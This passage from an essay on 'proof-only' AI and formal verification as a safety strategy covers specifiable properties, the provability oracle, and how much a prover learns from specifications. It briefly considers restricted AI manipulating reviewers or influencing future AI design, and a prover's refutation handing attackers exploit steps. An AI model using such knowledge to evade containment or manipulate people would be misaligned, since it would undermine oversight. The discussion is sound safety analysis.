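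His second reason is that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to ask directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

Both are right, and the better method depends on what people are unsure about. If they know the parts of a system but not the consequences of combining them, as with Spectre, a prover can find those consequences from a formal model. If they aren't sure of the basic facts, as with a new virus, formalizing their guesses won't improve them much.

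Finally, Hatfield-Dodds criticizes the idea of using AI to write verified software instead of deploying general AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect ordinary verified programs to match neural networks once a network has discovered the algorithm. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs will compete at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks an AI meant only as a tool won't remain one, because users can repeatedly ask it for the best next action and carry that action out.

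The same could happen to a proof-only system. Suppose it receives a detailed world model and a request to prove this:

> There is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to state G.

The usual way to prove such a statement is to give the sequence, so the proof is a plan for reaching G. The system wouldn't need any information about whether G was a repaired power grid or a ruined one. Whoever supplied the world model and chose G would be responsible for which it was.

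### Which safety properties people could specify today

The forum post *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* distinguishes three possibilities. People might be able to specify safe AI formally, in terms a computer can work with. They might be able to specify it only informally, in mathematical or philosophical terms that nobody can turn into a computation. Or they might never manage to specify it at all. People could use formal verification only in the first case.

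The distinction is more useful for single properties than for "safe AI" as a whole. One reader of the post made a similar point, suggesting that people could formally specify many critical parts of an advanced AI system even if they couldn't verify the whole. The examples in this section fall roughly into this order:

| Property | Can people specify it today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody logs in without valid credentials | Yes | Protection against stolen credentials |
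| A synthesizer never makes a listed sequence | Yes | Dangerous sequences that aren't on the list |
| A car never hits a pedestrian | Partly | A good model of pedestrians, roads and sensors |
| A synthesizer never makes anything harmful | Only informally | Knowledge of biology and of what customers will do |
| A program harms no other system | Only informally | The code and purpose of every other system |
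| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Only informally, and people disagree | A definition of harm, and knowledge of each user |

The first two are worth having. A stolen password or a new virus can defeat them, but they would stop many simpler attacks, and people could add to them as they learn more. Like memory safety, each needs only one definition for a great many machines.

For the last three, one can write a formula that looks complete. Ammann mentions limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. With H for "somebody is harmed", this might be:

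> P(H if the system acts) − P(H if it does nothing) ≤ b

A prover can work with this formula once somebody has defined H and "does nothing", but both are hard to define. For a car at full speed, doing nothing could mean braking, holding the steering wheel still or switching off the controller. A hospital system that detects a fatal overdose and raises no alarm satisfies the formula, because raising no alarm adds no risk compared with doing nothing, but most people would call that system unsafe.

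More knowledge of the world would narrow some of these gaps. A better understanding of biology would make the broad DNA specification more precise, and better data on pedestrians would improve the model for the car. Intent is harder to account for, because the same answer about the lethal dose of a painkiller might help a nurse prevent an accident or help someone commit murder. The chatbot may have no way to find out which person is asking.

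In other cases, people haven't yet decided what they want. Dickson's example is a genuine photograph that misleads people because someone posted it out of context. Even if a chatbot had exact information about when and where the photograph was taken and how each reader would interpret it, people could still disagree about whether showing it counts as misinformation.

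## What a specification tells a proof-only system about the world

Anyone who wants a proof about people, cells or power grids has to describe them to the proving system. This is a problem for proof-only AI, which is appealing largely because it doesn't know about such things. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* illustrates the appeal with an AI that designs a city's transport system. If the AI knows a great deal about what people approve of, its design may win reviewers' approval without working well. If it knows about transport but not about reviewers, their approval is better evidence that the design works. An AI with a good model of human psychology could also manipulate people more easily if something went wrong.

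*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) discusses STEM AI, a proposal to train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics. A proof-only system would have even less information about the world, since its training would leave out chemistry and engineering. STEM AI is supposed to be safe because it doesn't model people, but the overview notes that this also keeps it from helping anyone work out how to make other AI systems do what people want. It could therefore speed up the building of powerful AI without making that AI any safer.

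### The provability oracle

An extreme version of the idea is the Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. It comes from an imagined argument between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways the answers could do harm. Alice finally proposes that people choose a theorem in advance and that the AI send its proof to a checker. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and nobody sees the proof.

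Bob agrees that this might be safe, but calls it useless. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the mathematics of AI safety, and says his colleagues hardly ever know exactly which theorem they want. The oracle would have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades, but his own field by only a week or a month, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". When Alice suggests also letting the AI propose theorems, Bob replies that this would give it many ways to influence the design of future AI.

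Bob uses "useless" to mean that the oracle wouldn't protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems. *Relevant limited AI* presents this as an open problem, since nobody has described a plan that would prevent a catastrophe if people knew which theorems were provable. This standard is very demanding, and even a system that had saved most of the work on seL4 would fail it.

A 2022 proposal is to get more out of a restricted AI by asking it only mathematically specified problems. Even yes-or-no answers can add up to a complete design. If the design takes 1,000 bits to write down, people can ask whether a valid one starts with 0, then ask about each following bit in turn, and have the whole design after about 1,000 answers. The proposal predicts that this will work for software and computer chips and, less confidently, for molecular machines. But it names the lack of mathematical definitions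 of the questions people want answered as the main obstacle, which is close to Bob's complaint.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives 20 uses for a proof-only system, to refute the claim that it would be no help at all. Its author later estimated that only two or three were practical with the AI systems he expected in the near future. Some of the others would also require people to give the system a lot of information. One is to find the trading strategy that would have earned the most on past market data, and another is to find a simple neural network that predicts a particular person's recorded actions. Neither problem is well defined without the data, so the request has to include years of share prices or a detailed record of the person's behaviour.

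### What a specification conveys

Most of the information a specification gives about the world is in its axioms, meaning the definitions and assumptions that the proof may use. A theorem about a kernel needs a processor model and the kernel's code. A theorem about a controller needs equations for whatever it controls, and a theorem about a person needs a description of how that person may behave.

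A proof-only system could use constants to link one request to another. If 9.81 appears in a hundred requests about falling objects, the system could conclude that the objects are all in the same place, although it wouldn't know that the place is Earth or that the number is the acceleration due to gravity.

Names and comments don't affect the logic. To a system that has never read English, "patient" means no more than "x17", but it can still learn that two requests that use the same name are probably about the same kind of thing. Comments are riskier because a comment next to a formula restates it in English, and a system that received thousands of these pairs could start to learn English from them.

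The request itself is also information, because it implies that somebody cares about the theorem and doesn't yet have a proof. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

What a specification doesn't convey is the evidence for its assumptions. The reverse-thrust specification, for example, contains no measurements of tyres on wet concrete.

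### Three requests

Suppose someone asks a proof-only system to prove this lemma:

> For every prime p greater than 3, p² − 1 is divisible by 24.

The request needs only the definitions of ordinary arithmetic and reveals almost nothing except that someone wanted the result. A request to prove that 2²⁵⁵ − 19 is prime reveals slightly more. Cryptographers use this number partly because computers can calculate efficiently with primes just below a power of two. The system might guess that the person asking uses a binary computer, but it couldn't tell that the number is used to protect private messages.

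A second request concerns a kernel that keeps programs A and B apart:

> Whatever A does, the contents of B's private memory stay the same until B runs.

This request has to include the processor model and the compiled kernel, so it gives the system a detailed account of a computer. The system could also infer something about the people who built the computer. For example, the processor has a privileged mode that ordinary programs can't enter, which suggests that its designers expected some programs to misbehave. Removing the names of registers and functions would leave the design intact, along with any error messages stored in the kernel, because those messages are part of the code. The text "hello world" is part of the guarantee in the xv6 theorem about the console.

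The third request is about a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's blood. A simple model is:

> c′ = u/V − kc

Here c is the concentration of the drug, c′ is how fast the concentration changes, and u is the pump's rate. V is the volume of fluid the drug spreads through, and k measures how quickly the body removes it. With made-up numbers, suppose V is between 20 and 60 litres, k is between 0.1 and 0.3 per hour, and a concentration above 10 milligrams per litre is dangerous. If the pump never delivers more than 20 milligrams an hour and c starts at zero, then c never exceeds 10, because at that level the pump adds at most 20/20 = 1 milligram per litre each hour and the body removes at least 0.1 × 10 = 1.

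Removing names hides much more here than in the kernel request. The same equation describes how a heater warms a cold room, so the system could not tell medicine from heating. People can hide the numbers too, by choosing units in which the dangerous level, the smallest V, the smallest k and the highest pump rate are all 1. The proof never used the upper limits on V and k, so they can leave those out as well. The request then becomes:

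> If y starts at 0 and follows y′ = w/a − by, where w is between 0 and 1 and a and b are at least 1, then y never exceeds 1.

This covers more patients than the original theorem and contains no measurements of them. But a pump that delivers nothing would also satisfy it. Suppose the drug works only if its concentration eventually reaches 2 milligrams per litre. For a patient with V = 60 and k = 0.3, even the full rate of 20 raises the concentration to only 20/(60 × 0.3), or about 1.1 milligrams per litre. The system can find such problems only if the request includes the upper limits on V and k. Whatever the units, the request then reveals that two unknown quantities can each vary by a factor of three, and that y has to end up between one-fifth of the limit and the limit.

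| Request | What it has to contain | What removing names hides | What still shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lemma about primes | Ordinary arithmetic | Almost nothing | Someone wants the lemma |
| Isolation in a kernel | The processor model and the code | The labels people use | The computer's design, and any text in the code |
| A pump that never gives too much | One equation and a few limits | That the subject is medicine | The form of the equation |
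| A pump that also gives enough | The full range of patients | That the subject is medicine | How much the patients vary, and how narrow the safe range is |

The proof for a real pump may also depend on staff. If it assumes that a nurse answers an alarm within ten minutes, the renamed specification contains an outside input that always arrives within 600 seconds of a certain output. The system might reasonably suspect that something outside is reacting to that output, and the specification could no longer pass convincingly as a description of a heater in a cold room.

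### Hiding more than names

Companies have a similar problem when they pay an outside service to do their verification. *Outsourcing SAT-based Verification Computations in Network Security* (Duan and Al-Shaer, 2025) considers firms that want to check their network settings by solving a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. But the formula contains the network's configuration, and a solution may reveal a weakness in that configuration.

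The simplest disguise is to renumber the variables and swap true and false for some of them. Duan and Al-Shaer point out that this leaves the formula's statistics and the relationships between its solutions unchanged. For example, if two variables must be equal, the solutions are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping true and false for one variable changes them to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which still differ in both variables.

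They also propose turning the formula into equations and mixing them. In their example, the variables are 0 or 1, and x₄ to x₇ exist only to make the equations balance:

> x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ = 3
>
> −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₆ + x₇ = 1

One way to mix these is to replace the first equation with the sum of both, 2x₂ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇ = 4. Duan and Al-Shaer claim that nobody can recover the original without knowing how the user mixed the equations. That seems too strong, because here a solver can subtract the second equation from the new one. Another of their methods scrambles the solutions but doesn't change how many there are.

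Such disguises have a general limit. *On Hiding Information from an Oracle* describes someone who wants the answer to a question x but lacks the computing power to find it. She sends a powerful oracle a disguised question y and works out the answer to x from the reply. According to *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that for a large class of hard problems, what she sends to a single oracle must reveal more about x than its length. The proof relies on a widely believed assumption about how hard certain problems are. The class includes satisfiability and deciding whether a theorem has a formal proof below a given length. The result doesn't rule out hiding part of a question, as the change of units did for the pump.

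Two oracles can answer any yes-or-no question while learning only its length, provided they never cooperate. If they can plan beforehand but can't communicate while answering, the known method needs as many oracles as the question has bits. Copies of one AI are closer to the second case because they have all learned the same things. A kernel specification of a million bits would then need a million separate copies, and people would have to ask for the proof one bit at a time.

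Another approach is cryptographic. *BlindMarket* (2026) describes a protocol that lets two parties, each with a secret formula, find out whether both formulas can be true at once without revealing them to each other. But the search often has to guess the value of a variable, and the protocol relies on a separate rule to choose which variable. Most of an AI prover's work is making such choices well. If the AI made them under encryption, the owners of the computers wouldn't see the formula, but the AI would still be working with its content.

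### How much the system learns

The case for sending formal models anyway is that they are small and people choose what goes into them. Someone can read the definitions behind the xv6 theorem and the RISC-V model and list what they convey, which nobody can do for the text that general language models learn from. People can also leave out whatever the theorem doesn't need, and a more general theorem often reveals less. For example, a proof that a kernel protects itself from every possible program doesn't have to mention any program people run.

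Specification writers could also send the system false models along with the real ones. A system that had proved theorems about fifty different processors, most of them imaginary, would not know which ones existed. It would still learn what processors are generally like, unless the imaginary ones were very strange.

But a proof-only system that remembers its requests can learn from how they change. Suppose someone gives it a specification of sorting that requires only that the output be in order, and it proves that a program that always returns the empty list is correct. The next day, the person adds the condition that the output be a permutation of the input. That correction is evidence that the first result wasn't what the person wanted. After thousands of such corrections, the system could probably predict many of them, and it would have learned something about what people want. This weakens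 the premise that such a system lacks evidence about the world.

People could prevent this by starting a fresh copy of the system for each project and deleting it afterwards. Each copy would have to rediscover useful lemmas unless people gave it a library of earlier ones. But a library of lemmas about page tables and disk blocks would contain information about computers.

A failed security proof can be more dangerous than a successful one. If an operating system kernel doesn't isolate its programs, the proof system may return a refutation that lists the steps by which one program can change another's memory. The kernel's developers need those steps to fix the fault, but an attacker could send the same request and use the answer. Removing the names from the request wouldn't help, because whoever sent it can put them back. The system's lack of knowledge about the world offers no protection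 here, since it can describe the flaw precisely without knowing what a computer is for.

### When ignorance is worth its price

Experience at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, offers some evidence that people work more slowly when they don't know what their work is for. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls taking over a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them what the work was for, they finished nine in the next three months.

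Feynman gives the explanation most of the credit, but other things had changed too. He had replaced a manager who was neglecting the work, and the group began to run two or three problems at once. The soldiers were also excited to learn that they were helping to fight the war, but a prover has no obvious need for that encouragement. One of their cleverest improvements came from noticing that a mistake on one card spread only to nearby cards in each cycle, so they could recalculate about ten cards instead of fifty. A capable system could have found this pattern in unlabelled numbers without knowing the purpose of the calculation.

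Feynman also describes a more serious problem at Oak Ridge, the plant that purified uranium for the bomb. The Army knew how much uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much purified material, so it concluded there was no danger. But the plant was handling uranium dissolved in water, which slows neutrons down and makes them far more effective. Feynman estimated that a deadly reaction in water takes less than a hundredth as much uranium. A proof-only system given only the Army's figures could have proved the plant safe. People who leave facts out of a model to withhold information from the prover may leave out one that matters, and the proof won't reveal the omission.

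Keeping a proof-only system ignorant of the world therefore often makes it less useful, but how much less depends on the task. Memory safety probably offers the best trade-off, because the definition of a programming language contains almost nothing about people. Compilers and circuits are similar. To verify a kernel, the system must learn a lot about a computer, but still very little about anyone's psychology, so this task keeps most of the protection that Kumar and Garrabrant want. The pump is a reasonable trade-off too, as long as its specification needs only a few ranges and simple rules for the staff.

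The trade-off is much worse when the theorem is about how people think. To prove that a chatbot never talks anyone into a bad decision, a system would need a model of what persuades people, including the tricks that work on them. Changing the model's names and units would not make it safe to give to the system, because a system that could use it to rule out manipulation could also use it to find the most effective kind.
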